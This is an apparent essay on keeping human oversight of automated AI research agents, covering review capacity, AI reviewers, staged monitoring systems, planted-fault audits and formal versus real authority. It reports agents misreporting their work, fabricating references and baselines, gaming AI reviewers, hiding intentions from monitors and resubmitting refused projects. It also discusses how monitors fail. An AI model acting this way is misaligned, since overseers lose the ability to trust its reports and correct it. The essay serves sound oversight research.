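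The chance of catching a fault is coverage multiplied by the chance that reviewers spot the fault in work they check. Under the coverage formula, a display that halved the review time for each experiment would double coverage from 24% to 48%. If reviewers still spotted 70% of faults in the work they checked, the chance of catching any single fault would double to 34%. If faster reading cut the share they spotted to 35%, there would be no gain. Measuring the effect requires planting known faults in the work now and then and counting how many the reviewers catch.

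Fatigue affects reviewers' ability to catch widespread faults less than their ability to catch isolated ones. Suppose it halves their chance of spotting a fault in an experiment they review, from 70% to 35%. Their chance of catching a fault that affects only one experiment falls from 17% to 8%, but they still have an 83% chance of catching one that affects 20 of the 1,000 experiments.

### Backlogs

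If the company insists on reading everything but has only 60 hours a week to do it, the backlog grows by 310 hours a week, because each week's output takes 370 hours to read. After ten weeks, the backlog is 3,100 hours, or about a year's reading at that rate. If people read the work in order, they will still be on the second week's output in the tenth week, and the agents will have built eight weeks of further research on results that nobody has checked.

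Long waits begin well before reviewers are overloaded. Suppose the company puts all 60 hours into results, which is enough for 30 a week. In the simplest standard model of a queue, results arrive at random and review times vary a lot. The average time from report to decision is then one week divided by the difference between capacity and arrivals:

| Results reported a week | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average time to a decision |
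|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | Half a day |
| 24 | 80% | 1.2 days |
| 27 | 90% | 2.3 days |
| 29 | 97% | 7 days |
| 50 | More than 100% | Longer every week |

Going from 27 results a week to 29 adds only 7% to the work but triples the wait. A manager who wants quick decisions therefore has to leave reviewers some spare time, which will look wasteful in an ordinary week. Reviewers would probably read faster as the queue grew, so the queue might stay short while review quality dropped.

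A company in this position can slow its agents down or accept lower coverage. (It can also hire, but at present rates the hiring would have to keep pace with something that doubles in months.)

Slowing down means making the agents wait for people. To keep full review within 60 hours, the invented programme would have to shrink to about six proposals, 160 experiments and eight results a week, and leave 84% of its processors idle. The lost output grows as the agents improve, because full review would still allow only about 160 experiments a week even if they could run 10,000. Few companies would accept this for a whole programme, though it may be reasonable for a small amount of dangerous work.

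STOC chose a mild version, limiting each author to five papers. The committee said it wanted to keep the number of papers low enough for meaningful discussion. Each submission also needs a video in which an author explains the work, mainly to make sure the authors understand it. Making a video takes time, so the requirement may also discourage people from submitting papers they care little about.

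These measures would work differently on agents. An agent can produce an explanation with almost no effort, so requiring one wouldn't reduce the number of submissions. A cap would, and the company can enforce it more easily than a conference can. But if the agents in the invented programme could report only 20 results a week instead of 50, they would have to decide which 30 to leave out. The people would have less to read but would also know less about what the agents had found. Choosing the 20 at random from the full list would avoid giving that decision to the agents.

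Reviewing a smaller share of the work keeps the research moving, and it is sensible for most ordinary experiments if people choose it deliberately. They can decide which work must wait for a person, sample the rest, and mark unread results as unread so that nobody assumes they were approved.

Agents can also gain autonomy without anyone deciding that they should. Many of the researchers in *Atria Dawn* ran their agents in modes that skip permission checks, because otherwise a long run might stop in the middle of the night and wait for someone to click "approve". The team acknowledges that convenience, not a deliberate decision about authority, determined how much the agents could do on their own.

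## How far can AI reviewers extend human attention?

The people in the invented programme have time to read about 16% of what its agents produce. AI reviewers could read all of it, leaving people to read only what the reviewers pass on. There are four main ways to arrange this:

| Method | What the AI system does | What a person still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Condenses many experiments into a digest | The digest, and the logs behind anything doubtful |
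| Risk sorting | Ranks actions or experiments by the harm they could do | The hazardous and irreversible cases, in full |
| Automated review | Scores papers or code and lists faults | The flagged faults and the evidence for them |
| Whole-corpus display | Maps topics, scores and recurring faults across all the work | A few charts, then selected papers |

### Summaries

Thirty-word summaries of the programme's 1,000 weekly experiments would total 30,000 words, which would take two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewing the experiments themselves would take 250 hours.

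Agents already summarise their own work, but they leave most of it out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in thousands of real developers' sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven, and an AI model that saw only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Leaving out routine steps does no harm, but the reports were about as incomplete in sessions that later needed human correction as in the rest, so a reader couldn't use them to tell which sessions to worry about. The further agents strayed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

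A separate AI summariser that works from the logs doesn't depend on the agent's account, but it may not read everything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59–96% of these runs, depending on the model, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. A company can guard against this by having software record which files the summariser opens.

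Summaries also have to be more compressed as output grows. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would read about 100 million words in that time, so the summaries would have to be roughly 10,000 times shorter than the work. If the number of agents keeps pace with the world's AI computing capacity, the ratio reaches about a million by 2030.

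These figures overstate how much people need to read, because much of an agent's output is routine and nobody reviews everything a human researcher thinks either. But a digest of fixed length has to leave out more as the work grows. At ten times the invented programme's output, a two-hour digest would have room for three words per experiment.

### Sorting by risk

Risk sorting directs people's time to where a mistake would do the most harm. Simple rules can narrow the search a lot. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At one minute per action, one person could check those in 19 hours, while checking every action would take nearly 6,000 hours.

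Like any list, such a pattern misses harmful actions nobody thought of, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It also misses choices that do no damage but change what a result means.

Sun and colleagues tested whether AI monitors can find choices of that kind. They asked eight models which of an agent's decisions a user ought to verify, using three sets of 100 software tasks:

- SpecGAP: the researchers deleted 484 requirements from task descriptions, and the monitor had to work out which choices the descriptions left open.
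- SilentSwap: the monitor had to find the 500 changes that contradicted a project's documentation but still passed its tests.
- FeedbackTrace: the researchers cut off real sessions just before a user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection.

They also gave the monitors an organised version of each record, in which software had grouped related steps and linked them to their evidence. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 1:

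| Test set | Average of eight models, original record | Average, organised record | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Monitors did worse on long records, which are the ones people most need help with. On FeedbackTrace, three of the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the record raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53%.

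The researchers then built the method into Codex for five research tasks based on real problems. Codex disclosed the key issue in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. The issues included validation data that had leaked into training and a comparison between methods with unequal search budgets. Five selected cases can't show how often this would work. FeedbackTrace is also built from users' complaints, so it contains only decisions that a user noticed.

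### OpenAI's three stages

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a monitoring system that sorts model activity by risk in stages. Detectors that use little compute inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

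OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a critical security breach looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

Under this default, risky work pauses if an overloaded team fails to reach a conclusion. But the work could run for an hour between the first concern and the pause, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI has also described a monitor that pauses long sessions itself and asks the user whether to continue. Pausing limits the harm an agent can do while people investigate, but every false alarm interrupts the work.

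If the detectors pass on 95% of real problems, the investigators pass on 90% of those, and people recognise 80% of the ones that reach them, the whole system catches 68%. Later stages never receive the problems that earlier ones miss, so the detectors should flag too much rather than too little. OpenAI's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works.

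The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. If half of the invented programme's 10,000 GPU-hours went to monitored inference, the monitoring would use 1,000 GPU-hours and cost $3,000 a week. The same money would buy about 33 hours of human review, enough to read 13% of the experiments.

Investigators that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being honest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. Lermen points out that automated researchers looking for efficiency might adopt designs that don't reason in readable text.

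### Reviewers that score papers and code

An AI reviewer can predict a conference's decisions about as well as people can. Lu and colleagues built one with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, so the human figure is a low standard. Predicting acceptance is also different from checking that the work is sound.

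#### ResearchArena

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In its test, ResearchArena, three agents wrote 117 computer-science papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that sees only the paper, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between the scores for human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59).

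Three AI reviewers that could also read the code and logs gave lower scores. The researchers then inspected every paper and its files themselves:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, paper and files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
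| Too few experiments for the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

Some of the drop in scores may come from the second group's different models and instructions. The inspection is firmer evidence, because a number in a paper either matches the results file or doesn't. All three agents used models that are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The weakness of reviewing only the paper will probably last longer, since a better writer can make a missing experiment even harder to notice.

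#### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by putting known errors into papers. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The best one cost about 30 cents a paper.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, then tested AI reviewers on both the altered papers and untouched copies. The best detection rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. The Stanford reviewer found 41% of the astrophysics errors. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points, so a company can't assume that any capable model will do.

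Tools and instructions also affected how many errors the AI reviewers found. Given the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could only read them, and 91% when it could also run code. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), adding one sentence telling two older models to verify the work roughly doubled the number of errors they found, from a low base.

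#### False alarms use up the time

Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 1,000 of the invented programme's experiments, catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound experiments. People would spend about 12.5 hours a week clearing 50 false alarms. If they recognise 70% of the real faults it flags, they have a 56% chance of catching a fault that affects one experiment, compared with 17% from 60 hours of random reading.

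At ten times the output, the same reviewer would raise 500 false alarms, which would take people 125 hours to check. For the checking to fit within 60 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 2.4%, even if there were no real faults. At the 30% rate that Luo and colleagues measured, false alarms alone would take 75 hours with the current output.

Reviews of finished results can be just as demanding. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real flaws, but Litvak didn't measure how many. At that rate, the programme's 50 weekly results would generate about 2,560 comments, which would take 43 hours to read at a minute each.

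### Seeing all the research at once

Someone who reviews papers one at a time can't see that a whole agenda has narrowed. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built a set of linked charts to show such patterns and tried it on 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system. One chart places papers on similar subjects close together and shows where each new batch falls. Others track topics over time, compare fields, and show which faults tend to occur together. Another plots each paper's novelty against its review score, so people can start with the papers that rate highly on both.

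The charts suggest that weak comparisons with other methods became less common over the run, while papers that tested only one task, dataset or field became more common. A manager could then require a second dataset in the brief, perhaps after reading only a few papers to confirm the pattern.

However, the scores and lists of faults come from the same Stanford reviewer that did poorly in ResearchArena. About three-quarters of the FARS papers scored between 5 and 6. That reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25 points, so the ranking within this band may be mostly noise. The novelty measure is also crude because it rewards keywords that are rare in the collection, so an agent could look original by using unusual terms.

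Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews could compound, and domain experts have not yet formally evaluated the system. The topic charts depend less on the reviewer because they use the papers' own text and keywords. For now, they probably show where the research is going more reliably than the quality charts show which papers deserve attention.

### Shared blind spots

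All four methods could fail together if the reviewers have the same blind spots as the agents. As with people screening proposals, a second reviewer adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is nearly the case when a model reviews code written by another model from the same family, with no outside specification to check the code against.

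Models from different companies can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for people is 0.1 to 0.3.

Litvak's results allow a rough check on whether AI reviewers miss the same errors. The nine general-purpose model configurations on the leaderboard each missed between 29 and 64 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, all nine would have missed only about one error in 2,000. In fact, all nine missed 9 of the 100. Some overlap is unavoidable, because some errors are harder for every model and several configurations used the same model. Pooling their findings still raised the number of errors found from 71, for the best single configuration, to 91.

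The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system pointed out that it was missing. An agent that hides its failed attempts creates the same kind of omission.

A second AI reviewer may find more errors if it is a different model from the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

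If an AI reviewer's scores decide which work a company keeps, they also become a reward that agents can learn to exploit. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an adversarial test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. In the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) conclude that panels of varied models recover only some independence. They put more trust in checks that the agents can't write themselves, such as an executable test or a measurement on data the agents never saw.

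### Measuring how often reviewers fail

An AI reviewer that misses some faults can still be useful if the company knows what share it misses. The company could regularly plant faults in copies of real experiments and count how many the reviewer catches. If it caught 40 out of 50, its true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 67% and 89%.

The planted faults have to be realistic. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found almost everything, and the harder version involved deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A reviewer might also recognise planted faults as tests and behave differently on real work. Lermen raises the related problem that automated oversight is circular, since it needs a reliable, aligned overseer and nobody yet knows how to guarantee one.

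People also need to check some of the AI reviewer's judgements directly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 verdicts an AI model had given on whether the logs supported agents' claims. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human check rejected, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

Spot checks can also show which kind of error an AI judge makes more often. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared an AI judge's assessments of 908 review comments with those of experts. The judge rejected 41 comments that both experts considered correct and accepted 13 that both considered incorrect. A company using that judge to filter comments would wrongly discard more comments than it wrongly kept.

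Random checks of work that the AI reviewer did not flag can uncover faults that nobody thought to plant. Suppose people read 60 unflagged experiments a week, which takes 15 hours, and recognise 70% of the faults in them. If they find no faults in the first week, up to about 7% of the unflagged experiments could still be faulty. After ten weeks with no faults found, that limit falls to about 0.7%. The company would have to start again whenever it replaced the agents or the reviewer, so this assurance is hard to build up when new models arrive often.

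### Testing the people too

Ding and colleagues treat human oversight as another stage of checking that has to be shown to be reliable. A record that a person approved a result doesn't show whether they could tell good work from bad. The survey concludes that people catch agents' errors only when they see the right layer of the work, trust the agents about as much as they deserve, and have to meet a recorded standard.

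One experiment in the survey shows why the layer matters. When people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its program's output, the agent never completed a full task. The bugs were in code the people couldn't see, and the work began to converge once the feedback drew on the code itself.

The invented company could therefore also plant faults in the work that people review. Suppose two people each review the same 100 results, ten of which contain planted faults, and each approves 90. One rejects eight of the faulty results and two sound ones. The other rejects one faulty result and nine sound ones, which is no better than rejecting ten at random. Without the planted faults, their approval records would look equally good.

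## How do the levels work together, and which decisions should people keep?

A reviewer who spots every planted fault in the finished results still can't do anything about research that never got any compute. Each control point shows people a different part of the research, so each catches different problems:

| Control point | What people judge | What it catches | What it misses | Hours a week | At ten times the output |
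|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or brief | Graders, scoring rules, instructions | A wrong aim, before work starts | Qualities nobody thought to measure; single bad projects | 6 | About the same, but each mistake misdirects ten times as many experiments |
| Compute allocation | Budgets and records of use | Neglected directions; unexplained use | Bad research inside a well-funded direction | 2 | About the same, but each meeting covers ten times as much research |
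| Project gate | Proposals | Forbidden, infeasible or duplicate projects | Which ideas will succeed; ideas the agents left out | 20 | 200 |
| Experiment review | Plans, code, logs | Data leaks, unfair baselines, dangerous access | A narrowing agenda; lucky results | 250 for all, 20 for hazardous runs only | 2,500 for all, 200 for hazardous runs only |
| Result veto | Finished results and their evidence | Weak, false or overstated results | Questions nobody asked; harm already done | 100 | 1,000 |

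Overseeing rewards, budgets, proposals and hazardous runs takes 48 of the 60 hours available each week. The remaining 12 hours are enough to read six of the 50 finished results. At ten times the output, the proposals and hazardous runs alone would take 400 hours a week.

### Five faults

Suppose the grader for research on cheaper inference tests only short documents, while most customers send long ones. People could prevent this at the reward level, when they write the grader. After that, the fault becomes harder to notice because high scores look like good news. If results determine how compute is divided, this research direction gets more of it. New proposals cite the earlier scores, and each experiment is technically sound. Someone reviewing a finished result might eventually ask about long documents, but if that takes four weeks, 1,000 experiments will have gone into the wrong problem.

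Agents given identical instructions can crowd into one direction. When Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents no assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training (training a model on its own answers). Anthropic prevented this by assigning vague starting directions. The brief is the earliest level that can stop crowding. After that, the company could cap the crowded direction's compute or use the random draw that Fantl recommends to agents. Someone who reads proposals one at a time probably won't notice the problem. If 12 of the week's 40 projects answer only three different questions, nine of them, which use 2,250 GPU-hours, add little except replication. The company also loses whatever nine different projects would have found.

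Suppose the company has banned training models to evade its monitoring system, and an agent proposes a project to do this. The brief can state the ban, but an agent may misread or ignore it. The project gate is the earliest level at which a person can stop the project, provided the agent can't get compute without approval. If the project gets past the gate, an experiment reviewer might recognise it from the code. A result veto would come only after the company had a working method for defeating its own safeguards.

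A data leak rarely shows in a proposal, because an agent can plan to test on unseen documents and then write code that does something else. The first person who could catch a leak in that code is whoever reviews the experiment before it runs. If nobody catches it and five projects a week adopt the leaky result, then after four weeks 20 projects will have spent 5,000 GPU-hours, worth $15,000, on a false premise.

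An overstated result doesn't exist until the agent writes its report, so the result veto is the earliest level that can stop it. Suppose the agent reports that compression lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, when counting all its runs gives 0.6. The company might deploy the scheme and lose customers. Other agents will also treat 0.3 as the figure to beat, so a later scheme with an accurately reported loss of 0.5 points will look like a failure, and the agents may drop it.

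### How decisions at one level affect the others

Reviewers can choose only among the results that earlier decisions allowed. The programme produces about one finished result for every 20 experiments. With a 15% floor, alignment gets 150 experiments a week, which yield seven or eight results. If a score-based rule cut alignment to one experiment a week, reviewers would see an alignment result about once every 20 weeks. They could judge that result perfectly and still have almost no influence over the company's alignment research.

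Reviewers' findings also have to lead to changes earlier in the process. Suppose a piece of shared code leaks test data into 20 of the week's 1,000 experiments. Reviewers who read 240 experiments at random and recognise 70% of faults will catch three or four of the 20. If they only reject those, 16 or 17 leaky experiments get through that week and about as many the next, until someone fixes the shared code. Reviewers could also improve the grader by moving the test data to a scoring service that agents can't read, which would prevent many future leaks.

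Other findings should be handled at other levels. Reviewers could change the brief to require a full count of attempts if they keep finding unreported ones, or ask for a cap on work in one direction if they notice a dozen near-identical results there. OpenAI made this kind of change after its July security incident, when it began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

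### Formal and real authority

A company can give people the final say at all five levels while the agents still make most of the choices. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. A boss who learns enough picks the project she prefers. A boss who doesn't will accept the subordinate's suggestion, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could overrule any proposal. Ignoring the cost of her own effort, the boss can expect

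E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

where B is the value of her preferred project, E is the chance that she is well informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate is. The last term, α, is the share of B that she gets from the subordinate's preferred project.

Suppose the managers' preferred projects are worth 10, the agents' preferred projects are worth 6 to the managers, and the agents are always well informed. If managers have time to understand 20% of the decisions, the average project is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 to them. If output grows tenfold and their hours stay the same, they understand 2% and the average falls to 6.08. They still sign off on every project, but the agents have effectively chosen 98% of them.

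Accepting a project you don't understand is rational here only because the model assumes that the subordinate's project is no worse than doing nothing. Research projects can be worse than that. If 49 projects in 50 are each worth 6 and the other does 500 worth of damage, the average value is about −4, and a manager who can't tell them apart should refuse them all. So it makes sense, by default, to allow ordinary work and block hazardous work.

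Aghion and Tirole also explain that a boss might give up control on purpose, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. That argument is weaker for AI agents, which will keep searching after a refusal unless their training has taught them not to. The main benefit of delegating to them is the time it saves.

The model also has a version of the result veto, in which the subordinate starts work without permission and the boss can stop it later at a cost. She will do so only if the project's harm exceeds the cost of reversing it. In the invented programme, that cost rises quickly. Suppose a faulty compression result will eventually cost the company $5,000. Redoing the original project costs $750, so a reviewer would reject the result in its first week. Four weeks later, with 20 more projects built on it, reversing everything costs more than $15,000,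 and a manager who looks only at the money will let the result stand.

#### A trial with experts

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts control the choices they make with an AI agent. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. The specialists worked with Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

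The task included four analytical decisions and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The participants didn't know about the coin flip.

On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll the policy out or discontinue it, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier decisions.

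Both options were reasonable, so none of the participants made a mistake by agreeing with the agent, and the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad one. The concern is the combined effect of many such decisions. Fifty analysts working alone would have different preferences, some of which would cancel out, but agents that share a model may all have the same one. That preference could then settle thousands of choices that people believe they are making themselves.

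The participants mostly remembered what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent. This makes self-reports like those in *Atria Dawn* weaker evidence.

People may also become less able to make good decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes the skills needed for oversight. They want developers and employers to design agents and working practices that keep those skills in use. Their position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly the skills of someone supervising research agents would decline.

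### How to tell when people have stopped deciding

A refusal rate near zero is a warning sign that people may have stopped paying attention, but it can have other explanations. The agents might be proposing only good projects, or they might have learned not to propose anything people would refuse. Aghion and Tirole point out that any count of overruled proposals has to allow for this self-censorship. Planting a few bad proposals among the real ones, like planting faults in results, would show whether people are still paying attention.

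Refusals that change nothing are harder to spot. Suppose managers refuse four of the 40 proposals a week, which looks like a healthy 10%. If the agents resubmit three of the four under new titles and other managers approve them, the effective rate is 2.5%. To catch this, somebody should search the compute records a month later for projects that resemble the refused ones. A refusal can also stop a project without slowing the broader work it was part of. When OpenAI restricted Astra, for example, most of the freed compute went to other models.

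If proposals take half an hour to read but managers approve most of them within a minute, the agents are making the decisions. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with little time is more likely to accept a proposal unchecked, and suggest that a subordinate with a project the boss would dislike might therefore wait until it is urgent to propose it. The company should look closely at any group of unusual proposals that arrives just before a deadline.

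The company could also copy the trial. For decisions with two reasonable options, it could flip a coin to determine which one the agent recommends, then calculate

how often people choose A when the agent favours A − how often they choose A when it favours B.

The difference would be about zero if people ignored the agent and 100 points if they always followed it. In the trial it was 72. A high figure isn't necessarily a problem for minor technical choices, but for the agenda it would mean people have kept only formal authority.

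### Which decisions should people keep?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the case for keeping a decision is stronger when it matters a great deal to the boss, when she can't trust the subordinate with it, and when she already understands it well. They observe that head offices have traditionally decided on long-term investment and anything that affects the whole firm's image, while divisions have handled purchasing and manufacturing. People who work on AI research disagree about which decisions to keep when the subordinates are AI agents.

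#### Priorities and stopping decisions

OpenAI says it leaves priorities and stopping decisions to people. The case for this is that no experiment can settle what a company should want. For example, OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but has chosen not to because automated alignment research seems more urgent (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). A benchmark could show how much the models improved, but not whether the improvement was worth delaying alignment research.

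Another advantage of stopping is that people can do it before they understand what is wrong. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and get harder to interpret as models improve.

People can also take responsibility for decisions in a way agents can't. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, so the scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose what the agents did, and answer questions about it. This is a reason for a person to sign off on a published result even if an AI reviewer would judge it more accurately than the person would.

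People can sign off on a decision without understanding it, though, and those who keep only the largest decisions may know too little to make them. They choose priorities partly from results that agents produced and summarised, and they can pause a run only if something alerts them to a problem. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is gradually becoming less able to rely on its models' written reasoning to monitor them. The company also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would leave people less involved in the details of the research.

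A company also has a conflict of interest, since it loses ground to competitors if it stops its own research. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI should hold back on its own when necessary, but wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

#### Guidance throughout the work

The 2026 agenda for human-guided research calls for people to keep steering while the agents work. It separates research with a known destination, such as raising a score, from research that only has a direction, such as finding out why a result looks odd. People can check whether the agents have reached a known destination, but when there is only a direction, they have to judge the steps along the way, and one unnoticed early error can invalidate every line of work that builds on it. On this view, people who only review finished work have no chance to collaborate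 with the agents, and a company that sees human review as a bottleneck will eventually remove it.

This is a good argument for exploratory work. Kirgis and colleagues report that their agents repeatedly drifted away from instructions, and an occasional question from a person might have corrected them.

But guidance takes attention, people's scarcest resource, and it can make the work worse. In development tests by Wen and colleagues, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that chose their own. The second group tested an idea's least certain assumption with a quick experiment before committing to a full run, while the first had to go straight from planning to full execution. Those tests were informal, and a fixed workflow is a crude form of guidance. A person who steps in at a few important moments could avoid that rigidity but would have to know which moments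 matter.

Scientists' own preferences fall between these two positions. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that someone who delegates a data analysis still needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened, and whether the results can be reproduced. A scientist could check this afterwards from good records, without watching the agent work.

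#### Autonomy that agents earn

Researchers, AI developers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 favour requiring human approval according to how risky and how reversible an action is, then relaxing the requirements as agents prove reliable. This avoids spending 60 hours a week approving actions that almost never go wrong, and it bases each agent's freedom on evidence of its reliability instead of on convenience.

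How well it works depends on how costly a failure is. Suppose a review costs $45 and catches 80% of faults. If agents complete n runs without a fault, the company can be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3/n. Combining this with the earlier formula for when a review pays for itself gives:

| Loss from one fault | Review stops paying when the fault rate is below | Faultless runs needed to show this |
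|---|---|---|
| $30 | Review never pays | None |
| $2,000 | 2.8% | 107 |
| $100,000 | 0.056% | 5,333 |

Agents could earn freedom on medium-risk work within weeks. Collecting enough evidence for the most hazardous runs, at 40 a week, would take about two and a half years, and the company would probably have replaced the agents several times by then. The calculation assumes that the company learns of every fault and that agents behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

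Relaxing approval may also be hard to undo. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about fading skills, people who stop reviewing a kind of work could be worse at reviewing it when a new model makes review necessary again. The company could have them keep reviewing a small random share, which would preserve some skill and test whether the agents are still reliable.

#### Different delegation for different work

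Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, thinks "alignment research" covers jobs that are too different to treat alike:

- Empirical research: designing and running experiments for a given idea of what alignment means.
- Conceptual research: working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct work: making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data.

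Empirical research needs much the same skills as other AI research, so agents will probably be able to do a lot of it soon. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. A subtly misaligned agent could also do more damage in some kinds of research than in others.

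In the invented programme, this would let agents run most of the alignment experiments while people concentrated on the graders and on any work that changes the company's models. Cotton-Barratt thinks automating conceptual research would probably be good if it is possible, and doesn't conclude that people should keep it to themselves.

The categories overlap in practice, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. An agent running an experiment on deception has to decide what counts as a deceptive answer, which is a conceptual decision inside an empirical project. A company that delegates by category would need a way to notice such decisions, or agents would make many of the decisions it meant to reserve for people.

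#### Little direction where success is measurable

When a score captures what people want, the evidence for leaving agents alone is fairly strong. Wen and colleagues' agents easily beat the two researchers who had worked on the same problem. Human ideas gave no clear benefit in Anthropic's later experiments, and in *TasteVal* an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did. Wen and colleagues also question whether research needs good taste, if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, because trying enough different directions might work just as well.

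People still steered the research in all of these cases, because they chose the problem and built the score. Even the first agents' score could be gamed and was poor evidence of success at production scale. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. If so, human direction would matter as much as before, but people would give more of it through the reward.

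People may also find it harder to judge the solutions agents produce. For now, Wen and colleagues spend much less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. They expect that to change if people reward agents only for outcomes, because some of the methods that score best will then be hard for anyone to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their methods understandable, which would mean adding a second goal to the reward and perhaps accepting a lower score.
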